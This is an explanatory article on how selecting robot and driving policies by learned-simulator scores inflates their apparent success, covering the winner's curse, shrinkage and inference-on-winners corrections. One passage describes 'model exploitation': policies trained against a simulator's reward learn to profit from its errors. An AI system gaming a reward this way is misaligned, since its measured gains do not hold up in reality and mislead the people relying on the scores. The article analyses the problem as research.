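# Goodhart effects when robot and driving policies are selected in learned simulators

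## How learned simulators are used to choose policies

A robot policy is a program, usually a neural network, that turns readings from a robot's cameras and joint sensors into the robot's next movements. A driving policy does the same for a car's steering and speed. Developers produce more policies than they can test on real machines, so they increasingly test them in a learned simulator, or world model, which is trained on recorded data to predict the results of a policy's actions. They can then keep the policy with the best simulated score. But learned simulators make errors, and picking the best score favours policies whose scores those errors have inflated. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to make choices or guide behaviour.

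### Policies, checkpoints and the cost of real trials

In their survey *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) write a policy as p(a | o, l), a probability distribution over the next several actions a, given the current observation o and, optionally, an instruction l in ordinary language. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models. Developers take a large model already trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work, so that a single network can respond to many requests, such as "put the cup on the plate".

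During training, developers save copies of the network at intervals. Each copy is a checkpoint, and any of them could be the one that ends up on the robot. What the developers want to know about each is its real value, J. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, define this for a policy π as a success rate:

J(π) = Pr(the robot reaches a success state within T steps)

The probability accounts for variation in starting scenes and any randomness in the policy's actions. For a car, success might mean finishing a stretch of road without a collision.

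According to *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), developers commonly pick a checkpoint by its validation loss (its error on demonstrations held back from training), by the error in its predicted actions, by its success rate in trials, or by taking the last one. The two error measures require no robot trials, but they can mislead. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one policy copies a demonstration almost perfectly but makes one wrong movement that drops the object out of reach, while another strays slightly at many steps but finishes the task. Average error favours the first policy, even though it fails. When the same researchers ranked 12 checkpoints per training run on eight tasks in a conventional physics simulation, the ranking by validation loss had an average correlation of 0.52 with success. The ranking by squared action error had an average correlation of −0.22, which is no better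 than a random ranking.

Trials on a real robot measure success directly, but they are slow. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) describes how, in many benchmarks, a person still has to put the objects back in place before every rollout (one run of a policy from a starting scene), and how rigorous protocols rely on people to judge the outcome. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) puts manual testing at 14.8 rollouts an hour per robot station, with four hours of active human work per 100 rollouts. At that pace, 50 trials for each of 20 checkpoints would occupy a station for about 68 hours and a person for 40. *RoboDojo* (2026) went faster by standardising resets, completing 180 physical trials in 202 minutes. *ScaleEvals* cut the human work to five minutes per 100 rollouts by starting each trial from whatever scene the previous one left, but this gives up control over the starting conditions.

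Real trials are expensive, so researchers in robot manipulation typically compare policies on only 20 to 30 of them, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). If one policy truly succeeds 55% of the time and another 45%, 25 trials of each will put them in the wrong order about one time in five.

### One evaluation, step by step

Conventional physics simulators can test policies without a real robot, but engineers have to model every object and tune its behaviour, and matching the simulated images to real camera footage can take months. A learned simulator gets both appearance and motion from data. Most current ones are video generators that take robot actions as input. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) built its simulator by fine-tuning Google's Veo 2 video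 model on a large set of robot recordings.

An evaluation in that system starts with an instruction and one real frame from each of the robot's four cameras. The policy receives these as it would on the robot and outputs a one-second block of 50 actions. The video model takes the current frames and the arm positions those actions command, and predicts the frames the cameras would record. The predicted frames go back to the policy, which outputs its next actions, and the cycle repeats until the rollout is eight seconds long. No real images are used after the start, so a mistake in one predicted frame can affect both the policy's next action and the next prediction, and mistakes can accumulate.

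A person or a model must then judge whether the robot in the video completed its task. The Gemini Robotics Team had people mark each video as a success or a failure. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts images, score progress from 0 to 5. Automated judging is harder with generated video than with real footage because the video itself may be wrong. Jeon and colleagues describe a policy that picks up the correct object, which then vanishes from the generated frames; a judge limited to pass or fail would count this against the policy. Errors in the video can also make a policy look better than it is. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) instructs its judge to penalise objects that move when the gripper is near but not touching them, or that keep coasting towards the goal after the gripper has withdrawn.

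The last step is to repeat the rollout from many starting scenes and take the average. If r̂ᵢ is the verdict on rollout i (1 for success, 0 for failure) and there are N rollouts, the simulator score is

Ĵ(π) = (r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂_N) / N

Learned simulators are attractive because they can run many trials quickly. Jeon and colleagues generated 4,186 rollouts for eight policies in about 100 hours of computing on one type of data-centre chip, and that work can be split across many chips. The same number of manual trials would take one robot station about 280 hours at the pace Sandhu and colleagues measured.

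### What a simulator score contains

The score is an estimate of J, and its error has two parts that behave very differently:

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + b(π) + e(π)

Here b is the policy-specific bias, the difference between the score the policy would get from unlimited simulator rollouts and its real value. The sampling noise, e, is the remaining error due to the finite number of rollouts.

Suppose the task is to pick up a cup and place it on a plate, and policy A succeeds 60% of the time in the real world. It sometimes grips the cup too near the rim, and the cup slips. The recordings used to train the simulator contain few slips, so the generated video often shows the cup rising with the gripper when it would really slip. Over unlimited rollouts, A would succeed 70% of the time in the simulator, so b is +0.10. A developer runs 50 rollouts and counts 38 successes, a score of 0.76. The remaining +0.06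 is e, which arose because this batch happened to include more easy scenes than usual or because randomness in the policy and the video model happened to favor A.

More rollouts reduce the sampling error e. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the long-run success rate in the simulator and N is the number of rollouts. For policy A, this is about 0.065 with 50 rollouts and 0.0065 with 5,000. But the score then settles at 0.70, even though the cup still slips in reality. The bias also includes any systematic mistakes by the judge, because the score depends on the judge as well as the video model.

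The bias can be positive or negative, and it can differ between closely related policies. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) tested a world model using a physics simulator in place of reality. The world model underestimated the success rate of a policy whose rollouts were in its training data, but overestimated the success rates of copies of that policy with random noise added to their actions. One of these overestimates was 0.50, when the true success rate was 0.09.

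For choosing between policies, only differences in bias matter. Subtracting one score from another gives

Ĵ(A) − Ĵ(B) = [J(A) − J(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

If the simulator lowers every policy's success rate by 20 points, the middle bracket is zero and the ranking stays the same. Roughly this happened in the Veo system, which predicted success rates below the real ones but largely preserved the order of the policies. Such an offset doesn't affect which policy is chosen, but it matters when deciding whether a policy is good enough to deploy. Now suppose policy B has a real success rate of 0.65 and a bias of −0.05, because the video model badly renders B's way of releasing the cup. In the long run B scores 0.60 and A scores 0.70, so the developer picks the worse policy, and running more rollouts doesn't correct the error.

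### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

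*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Only the regressional and extremal forms are needed here. The causal form concerns interventions that break the link between measure and goal, and the adversarial form concerns agents with goals of their own.

In the regressional form, selecting on a noisy measure also selects for its noise. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure M as the goal G plus a normally distributed error. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has a large positive error, so its G will tend to be lower than its M. This can happen even if no one cheats and the measure is right on average. If 20 checkpoints all succeed exactly 60% of the time and each is run for 50 rollouts in an unbiased simulator, the best of the 20 scores will almost certainly be above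 60% by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In a simulator score, differences in b contribute to it in the same way as e does. Choosing the top score is still sensible under this model, since candidates with higher scores are better on average.

In the more serious extremal form, selecting hard on a measure leads to cases where it no longer tracks the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for, so its readings track storm damage on ordinary days but not on the days that matter most. A learned simulator is similarly limited by its training data. If the recordings show grippers closing on cups at moderate speed, the predicted frames may be accurate for every policy that moves that way. But if a policy flings the cup at the plate, which the recordings don't cover, the video model may well show the cup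 landing upright. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two forms to interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

The severity of the Goodhart effect depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the effect is weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are rare but not negligible, and the measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top values, so that past some point higher-scoring candidates tend to be worse. Errors in a success rate cannot follow a power law, because the rate lies between 0 and 1. But a simulator that is accurate for most policies and greatly overestimates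 a few poses much the same danger, because those few will rank near the top.

### Three strengths of selection

How much of this a developer encounters depends on how strongly they optimise the score. The mildest use is to rank a fixed set of policies, as Jeon and colleagues did with eight publicly available policies and the Gemini Robotics Team did with eight checkpoints. These policies existed before anyone scored them in the simulator, so their development had not favoured policies that benefit from its errors. With only eight candidates, luck also has a limited effect, though a single policy with an unusually large b can still rank first.

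Searching over hyperparameters and checkpoints puts more selection pressure on the simulator's scores. Hyperparameters are the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the mix of data. Five learning rates, three data mixes and 12 checkpoints per run make 180 candidates, and a lucky batch of rollouts or a bias in the simulator can inflate the score of any of them. The problem also occurs with conventional simulators. The benchmark *WireCraft* (2026), which uses one, kept the three best checkpoints of each policy as judged on the evaluation rollouts themselves, and warns that the resulting figures are "an optimistic, best-observed estimate." If the developer uses the scores to decide which settings to try next, the search also begins to move towards policies that the simulator overrates.

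Training a policy against the simulator's score is the strongest form of selection. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Hou and colleagues review a growing number of systems that do this entirely inside a world model. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), for example, the reward is a 0 or 1 that GPT-4o assigns to the generated video after being told in the prompt that the video may contain artifacts. The algorithm therefore maximizes J + b, and nothing in the reward separates the two terms. Sampling noise largely averages out over many updates, but the bias remains. If flinging the cup earns a 1 in the simulator, every update that makes flinging more likely looks like progress. Researchers call the result model exploitation, a gain in the simulator that comes from its errors and is absent or reversed in reality.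 Ranking can only pick an existing candidate that happens to benefit from such an error, whereas training can produce a policy that no developer would have thought to include.

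## Why the top-scoring policy is overrated

Suppose a developer has 100 policies that all succeed exactly 70% of the time in reality, and a simulator with no bias towards any of them. The developer gives each policy 50 rollouts. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points, so roughly two thirds of the scores will fall between 64% and 76%. The highest of 100 scores tends to lie about 2.5 standard errors above the average, near 86% (just over 85% by the exact binomial calculation). The policy with that score will still succeed only 70% of the time on a real robot.

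The size of this winner's curse depends on m_N, the average value of the largest of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. m_N is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which works for N from 2 to 100 million. Because of the double logarithm, m_N grows very slowly as N increases.

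### Unbiased scores have a biased maximum

The effect doesn't require the policies to be equally good. Let J₁, …, J_N be their real values, and suppose each score is unbiased, so that E[Ĵᵢ] = Jᵢ. Jensen's inequality states that, for a convex function f, the average of f(X) is at least f of the average of X. The maximum of a list of numbers is a convex function of the list, so

E[maxᵢ Ĵᵢ] ≥ maxᵢ E[Ĵᵢ] = maxᵢ Jᵢ

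The same result follows without convexity. The truly best policy is one of the candidates, so the top score in each batch of rollouts is at least as high as that policy's score. Over many batches, the best policy's score averages to its real value, so the top score averages at least that much. The two averages are equal only if the best policy always has the top score.

The winner may not be the best policy, and then its own real value is lower still. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a paper on choosing between treatments after a randomised experiment, keep these shortfalls apart. In the terms used here, the overestimate is the winner's score minus the winner's real value, and the regret is the best candidate's real value minus the winner's. They are linked by an identity:

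overestimate = (winner's score − best candidate's real value) + regret

In the opening example, the overestimate is 16 points, but the regret is zero because no candidate was better than the chosen policy. The overestimate matters to a developer deciding whether the chosen policy is good enough to deploy, while the regret matters if the developer only wants the best candidate.

### A worked example with simulator bias

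Now suppose the policies differ in real value, and the simulator has a different bias for each one. The real values are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ_J. The biases are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ_b, and are independent of the real values. Every policy gets enough rollouts to make sampling noise negligible. The scores then have a standard deviation of S = √(σ_J² + σ_b²), and the winner's score averages μ + m_N S.

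A policy that scores ten points above the mean could be ten points better than average, or it could be average with a ten-point bias in its favour. Usually it is some of each. With normal distributions, the share of the advantage that is real averages

λ = σ_J² / (σ_J² + σ_b²)

which statisticians call the reliability of the score. The rest follows from λ:

- winner's real value = μ + λ m_N S
- best candidate's real value = μ + m_N σ_J
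- overestimate = (1 − λ) m_N S
- regret = m_N (σ_J − λS)

If 100 policies have an average real success rate of 60% and both standard deviations are 5 points, then S is 7.07 points and λ is one half. The winner's simulator score is 77.7%, which is 17.7 points above the mean, but half of that lead is bias, so its real success rate is about 68.9%. The policy with the highest real success rate succeeds about 72.5% of the time. The overestimate is 8.9 points and the regret is 3.7 points. Choosing by simulator score is still much better than choosing at random, which would give 60% on average.

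*Decision System Engineering* (2026) writes the same overestimate as √(V(1 − λ)) m_N, where V is the variance of the score's total error from all causes. We can therefore include sampling noise in the example by adding its variance to σ_b². With 50 rollouts per policy, the standard error is about 6.9 points, which raises the overestimate to 18.5 points and the regret to 6.2. With 5,000 rollouts, they drop back to 9.0 and 3.7. After the first few thousand rollouts, the developer gains almost nothing from running more.

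A larger overestimate doesn't always mean a larger regret. If the policies are nearly identical, with σ_J at 1 point and σ_b still at 5, the overestimate is 12.3 points but the regret is only 2.0, since even the best policy isn't much better than the rest. If the policies differ widely, with σ_J at 15 points, the overestimate falls to 4.0 and the regret is 1.9, because the best policies stand out despite the errors. For a given σ_b, regret is highest when σ_J is about 0.8σ_b, because the policies then differ enough for the choice to matter but not enough for the simulator to rank them reliably.

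### More candidates and shared errors

The table below shows the effect of the number of candidates when σ_J and σ_b are both 5 points and rollouts are unlimited. All figures are in percentage points, and the first three result columns are differences from the mean policy.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's real value | Best candidate's real value | Overestimate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
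| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | 11.5 | 16.2 | 11.5 | 4.7 |

In this model, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the winner's simulated score by 5.2 points and its real score by 2.6. This real improvement depends on the biases being normally distributed. If the simulator instead greatly overrates a few unusual policies, a wider search can lower the winner's real score.

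The table also assumes that the errors are independent, which is unlikely for checkpoints. Two copies of a network saved an hour apart will grip the cup in much the same way, so the simulator will make nearly the same mistake about both. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this situation for language-model programs that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite with the best test score. They split each candidate's error into a part shared by all candidates and an individual part. The shared part shifts every score equally and doesn't affect which candidate wins, so only the individual part enters the winner's-curse formula.

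Suppose the biases of the 100 policies have a correlation of 0.8. Then 80% of the bias variance is common to all of them, and the individual part has a standard deviation of 2.2 points instead of 5. The overestimate due to selection falls from 8.9 points to 2.3, and the regret from 3.7 to 1.1. But the winner's score still includes the shared bias, which has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so the score could easily be several points too high or too low for reasons unrelated to selection.

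Checkpoints from one run also tend to have similar real values, which offsets part of the gain. If the real values also have a correlation of 0.8, the differences between them shrink as much as the differences between errors. Reliability stays at one half, so the simulator is no better at telling the checkpoints apart, but a wrong choice matters less because their real values are closer. The overestimate is 4.0 points and the regret is 1.6.

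Hu and Tang also checked this kind of model against real selection. They had language models propose four rewrites at a time, and scored every rewrite on both a small selection set and several hundred held-out questions. Across nine settings, the fraction of the winner's lead over the average candidate that survived on held-out questions differed from the normal model's prediction by 0.064 on average. The normal model overestimated this fraction where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, and using the actual distribution of effects cut the error to 0.034. With only 16 selection questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead survived. Repeated selection on the same questions made the problem worse. After many rounds, the final program's score on its selection set was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy with 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. These errors come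 from having few selection questions, so they correspond to sampling noise in a simulator. The comparison used no robotics data, but the arithmetic of choosing a maximum is the same.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect one of its common names. Smith and Winkler wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, a manager who always follows this advice will be disappointed on average. What the paper calls "expected disappointment" is the overestimate described above.

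Their theorem needs only the assumption that each estimate is unbiased given the true values. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the proof in one line. Write w for the winner and * for the truly best option:

Ĵ_w − J_w ≥ Ĵ_w − J_* ≥ Ĵ_* − J_*

The left inequality holds because the winner's true value cannot exceed the best policy's, and the right one holds because the winner has the highest score. The last term averages zero, so the overestimate averages at least zero. The errors don't have to be normally distributed, independent or equal in size.

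In Smith and Winkler's examples, the expected disappointment is already 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three equally good options. It is smaller when the options differ, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced a set of figures for this case that a simulation error had made too low. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.22 in the original paper. At two standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best one 92% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.21. A developer can therefore usually pick the right policy and still overestimate its performance.

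A small example shows how correlation between estimation errors affects the expected disappointment. Two options have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks it. If the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low the other half, so the expected disappointment is zero.

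### Simulation optimization bias

A training algorithm searches a continuous range of policies instead of a short list. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, prove the matching result for that case. They train robots in a conventional physics simulator whose settings, such as masses and friction, are uncertain. Write θ for the policy's parameters, ξ for one draw of the simulator's settings, and J(θ, ξ) for the policy's expected reward under those settings. The goal is a policy that does well on average over all settings, J(θ) = E_ξ[J(θ, ξ)]. Training can only use n sampled settings, so it maximises

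Ĵₙ(θ) = (J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)) / n

The simulation optimization bias is the average best score on the sample minus the best value truly available:

E[max_θ Ĵₙ(θ)] − max_θ J(θ)

The difference between the winner's expected score and the best policy's value cannot be negative. For any policy θ, the highest score on every sample is at least Ĵₙ(θ), so averaging over samples gives E[max_θ Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ J(θ). This holds for every θ, including the best one. Muratore and colleagues prove the same result using Jensen's inequality. The winner's own overestimate is larger than this difference by the regret, which they call the optimality gap.

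They illustrate this with a person strapped into a catapult who doesn't know whether they are on Mars or Venus. The person must use a record of earlier launches to set the spring so that they fly as low as possible on average. If Venus happens to be overrepresented in the record, the setting that looks best will suit Venus too well, and its recorded average will tend to be better than its true average.

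The bias shrinks or stays the same as the number of settings, n, increases. An average over n + 1 settings is also the average of the n + 1 smaller averages that each leave one setting out. On each smaller average, no policy can score higher than the best policy for that average, so the expected top score with n + 1 settings is no higher than with n. Muratore and colleagues use an estimate of the bias to decide when to stop their training algorithm, SPOTA.

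The proof assumes that the real world's settings come from the same distribution as the simulator's. That can be reasonable if the only unknowns are a robot's exact mass and friction. But sampling more versions of the simulator doesn't remove a mistake they all share, so the result doesn't apply to a learned simulator's policy-specific bias.

### Shrinking scores towards the mean

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about the real value, to be combined with what the developer would expect of such a policy beforehand. For the normal model above, this gives

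J̃ᵢ = μ + λ(Ĵᵢ − μ)

Shrinkage moves each score towards the mean, and it moves less reliable scores further. In the example, the winner scored 77.7% and λ was one half, so its shrunken estimate is 60 + 0.5 × 17.7, or about 68.9%, which matches its average real value. A raw score is unbiased for a policy picked in advance. A developer who has already seen the scores needs the shrunken estimate, because it is right on average among all policies with the same score.

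If all the scores are equally reliable, shrinkage keeps the policies in the same order, so the developer makes the same choice, with the same 3.7 points of regret. Only the estimate of the chosen policy's performance changes. The order can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose, in a simulator without bias, one policy scores 74% on 500 rollouts and another scores 78% on 20. Their standard errors are about 2 and 9 points. With μ at 60% and σ_J at 5 points, the estimates are 72% and 64%, so the policy with the lower score is the better choice.

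Berman and colleagues reach a compatible result in their simulations of randomised experiments with equally sized groups. No single correction was best for every purpose. To minimise regret, they recommend choosing the group with the highest raw average, even in settings where a correction estimates that group's value better. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022), which studies shrinkage with a prior distribution estimated from the data, similarly shows that regret goes to zero faster than the error in the estimated values.

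λ is hard to estimate. Ben-Haim objects more generally that the analyst has to get the probability distributions from somewhere. Hu and Tang could work out the noise from the candidates' answers to individual questions. With 16 questions, shrinkage cut the gap between the winners' average estimated lead and the held-out figure from 5.0 points to within 0.6. A developer can also estimate the total spread, the sampling noise and μ from simulator scores. But the scores don't show how the remaining spread divides into real differences and bias. A remaining spread of 7.07 points could come from real differences alone (σ_J = 7.07), from 5 points each of real differences and bias, or from bias alone among 100 equally good policies. The winner's real lead would be 17.7, 8.9 or 0 points respectively. A developer who corrects only for sampling noise implicitly assumes that there is no bias. Estimating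 σ_b requires real results for at least some policies.

The shape of the prior matters too. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to it after selection, and they let the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments to reduce that sensitivity. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) tested the usual normal prior in simulations based on data about economic mobility in American neighbourhoods. It reduced but did not eliminate the bias in the estimates for the top-ranked neighbourhoods.

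### Inference on winners

Andrews and colleagues' own method needs no prior for the real values. It considers only the scores with which the policy could have won. If the runner-up scored 76%, the winner must have scored above 76%, or it would not have won. The winner's score therefore follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. The estimate is the true value at which the observed score would be the median of that truncated distribution. It is too high half the time and too low half the time, whichever policy wins.

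For example, suppose the scores are independent with a standard error of 6.5 points, and the winner scores 78%. If the runner-up scores 66%, the corrected estimate for the winner is 77.7%, almost the same as the raw score, because the winner would probably have come first even with worse luck. The estimate falls to 75.6% with a runner-up at 72%, and to 64.9% with one at 76%. A near tie suggests that the winner may have needed a lot of luck to come first.

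Such large corrections make the method unstable when the top scores are close. Andrews and colleagues applied it to a fundraising experiment with 37 versions of a letter. The best version brought in $1.52 per recipient and the next best $1.51. The conventional 95% confidence interval for the best version was $0.83 to $2.20. The corrected estimate was −$7.49, with an interval from −$47.66 to $1.42, even though a donation can't be negative.

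An alternative is to use an interval wide enough to cover all the candidates at once, including the winner. For 100 independent scores, that means about 3.5 standard errors either side instead of the usual 1.96. Andrews and colleagues combine the two approaches in a hybrid that applies the truncation argument but keeps the answer inside such a wide interval. For the letter, the hybrid gave an estimate of $0.20 and an interval of $0.19 to $1.47. In simulations based on the same experiment, the conventional estimate had a median bias of +$0.61 and the hybrid −$0.18. The hybrid estimates varied more, however, so their typical error was about the same, at $0.64 compared with $0.61 for the conventional estimates.

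A developer could also choose the winner on one set of rollouts and score it on another. Andrews and colleagues show that this sample splitting is valid but wastes data, which matters when data are hard to collect, as in real robot trials. Simulator rollouts are easy to generate, so scoring the winner on fresh ones is the simpler way to remove the luck from its simulator score, though any bias in the score remains.

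The method of Andrews and colleagues assumes a fixed list of candidates and approximately normal scores whose variances and correlations are known or well estimated. It also assumes that each score is centred on the quantity the developer cares about. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) points out that published corrections for the winner's curse, including this one, generally rely on some form of that last assumption. A simulator score is centred on J + b, so the method estimates the success rate the winner would have over unlimited simulator rollouts. In the example with 100 policies, the standard errors and the correction both shrink to zero as the number of rollouts grows. The corrected estimate settles at 77.7%, with a very narrow confidence interval, for a policy that succeeds 68.9% of the time.

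## Why fresh rollouts or a second model do not remove systematic error

A developer who doubts the winner's score can run the winner again. The new score is

Ĵ′(w) = J(w) + b(w) + e′(w)

where e′ is the sampling noise in the new rollouts. These rollouts played no part in the choice, so e′ averages zero, but the bias b(w) remains in full. In the earlier example of 100 policies with 50 rollouts each, the winner's score averages 84.8%. Fresh rollouts bring that down to 72.7%, but the policy's real success rate is 66.3%.

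The developer could instead train a second simulator on separate recordings and use it to score the winning policy. Bastani and colleagues show that the equivalent safeguard can fail completely for organisations that use a statistical model to choose treatments, prices or placements and then to estimate how much those choices will help.

### Four common justifications

In their setting, an organisation has records of people with characteristics x who received a treatment t and had an outcome y. It trains a model on these records to predict y for any combination of x and t. A policy here is a rule that assigns each person a treatment, and the organisation picks the policy with the best predicted outcomes. It uses predictions because the records don't show how a person would have fared under a different treatment. Bastani and colleagues call this way of assessing policies model-based evaluation.

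A survey of the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 found 55 papers that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of the 53 evaluated the policy with the same model that had chosen it. The most common defence of the evaluation was the model's accuracy, which 25 papers cited. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. Nine gave confidence intervals, but none accounted for the effect of optimisation. The survey covered one journal and included only papers whose abstracts reported a gain, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

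Bastani and colleagues test four justifications:

- **Accuracy:** the model predicts held-out data well, changes little when retrained, and is calibrated, so that about 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance do succeed.
- **Random assignment:** chance decided who received which treatment in the records.
- **A well-specified model:** the family of models is rich enough to include the true relationship.
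- **Sample splitting:** one model chooses the policy, and another, trained on separate data, evaluates it.

Nearly unbiased predictions and data splitting together seem to make a sound argument. The predictions should be close to unbiased if the model is accurate and the data come from random assignment, or if the model family is well specified. Splitting the data then prevents the evaluation from reusing the random errors that influenced the choice of policy.

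The argument fails because accuracy is an average over the treatments people received in the past, and the new policy assigns different ones. Let R(x, t) be the evaluation model's prediction minus the true average outcome. With sample splitting, the model-based estimate for a policy π averages

J(π) + average of R(x, π(x))

The second term, the policy-specific bias, can be large even if R is small across most of the records, because the policy may favour the few combinations of person and treatment where R is large. It remains even if the organisation uses four separate samples to train the first model, choose the policy, train the second model and evaluate the policy.

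### A model that is wrong in a small region

The first counterexample has a single treatment variable t, such as a dose, that ranges from 0 to 1. The benefit rises linearly from 0 at no dose to 1 at t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at the full dose. The analyst has unlimited, noise-free data with randomly assigned doses and fits a straight line through the origin. The least-squares slope is (1 + t₀)/2.

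If t₀ is 0.99, the fitted line has a slope of 0.995 and explains 96% of the variation in outcomes, with a typical error of about 0.06. The line keeps rising, so the analyst picks the full dose and expects a benefit of 0.995. The real benefit is zero, while a dose of 0.99 would have given 1. A second line fitted to a separate half of the data has the same slope and gives the same false prediction.

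This model is accurate and stable, and the example includes random assignment and sample splitting. The example lacks only a well-specified model family, because no straight line fits the true curve. An analyst could have found the error by plotting it against the dose. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the sudden drop is artificial and say they needed it because the example has only one variable. With dozens of variables, a model can be wrong in many more places without losing much average accuracy, and no single plot would show them all.

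### A correct model family with a penalty

The second counterexample satisfies all four justifications. An agency can send each person to town A (t = 0) or town B (t = 1). The outcome is c·x plus noise in both towns, where x is a personal characteristic that follows a standard normal distribution, so the choice of town makes no difference. The agency fits

predicted outcome = β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx

This family includes the true model, with β₂ = c and the other two coefficients equal to zero. But by chance, nearly everyone in the records went to B. For those people tx equals x, so the data show that β₂ + β₃ is about c but provide little information about how c is divided between the two coefficients.

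The agency uses ridge regression, a form of regularization that keeps estimates more stable when data are scarce by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. Putting all of c on one of two coefficients gives a sum of c², while dividing it equally gives c²/2, so the fitted model assigns about c/2 to each.

The model correctly predicts c·x for a person in B. It wrongly predicts c·x/2 for a person in A, but so few people went to A that the average error is tiny. When x is negative, the model predicts a loss half as large in A as in B, so the agency sends that person to A. Averaged over everyone, the predicted gain is c/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2c, but the real gain is zero.

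A second model trained on new records has the same penalty and the same shortage of people in A, so it divides c in the same way and also predicts the gain. Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the records grow, the prediction error and the differences between separately trained models can both shrink to zero while the false gain stays at about 0.13c or more. In their proof, the share of people sent to A can shrink as the records grow. In a fixed setting with a well-specified model, the false gain eventually disappears, but the agency can't tell from accuracy and stability whether it has enough data.

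### A simulation with nothing to gain

Bastani and colleagues also built a realistic test based on refugee resettlement. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed assigning refugees to places where a model predicts they are most likely to find work. Published model-based estimates of how much this would increase employment range from 22% to 75%.

The simulation has 43 locations and draws refugees' characteristics from published American figures. Half of a person's chance of employment depends on those characteristics and half on the location, with no interaction between them. Each location takes a fixed number of people, so swapping two people changes who is likely to find work but not how many, and no assignment can beat a random one.

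In each of 250 runs, a model trained on data from 33,000 refugees assigned 1,000 new ones. Model-based evaluation showed false gains of around 60% with the kind of model used in the 2018 work, and smaller false gains with penalised logistic regression and random forests. All three kinds of model looked accurate and well calibrated. Evaluating the assignment with models retrained on resampled data reduced the false gain for the 2018 type but left it large, and did not reduce it for logistic regression. It removed most of the error for random forests, but not in other versions of the simulation. Importance weighting, which relies on refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, was right on average but too variable to be useful.

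The simulation shows that the method can produce large estimated gains where none exist, but it does not show that real refugee matching has no benefit. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated the original American assignments in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. The model-based gain was 13.2 percentage points. Importance weighting gave 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 28.8, and a doubly robust estimate, which combines weighting with the model, gave 9.6, with an interval from −4.5 to 23.6. They conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original result, but the intervals are wide enough to include a true gain half the size of the model-based estimate. They also suggest that regularization may have made their models understate the differences between locations, in which case the estimated gain would be too low.

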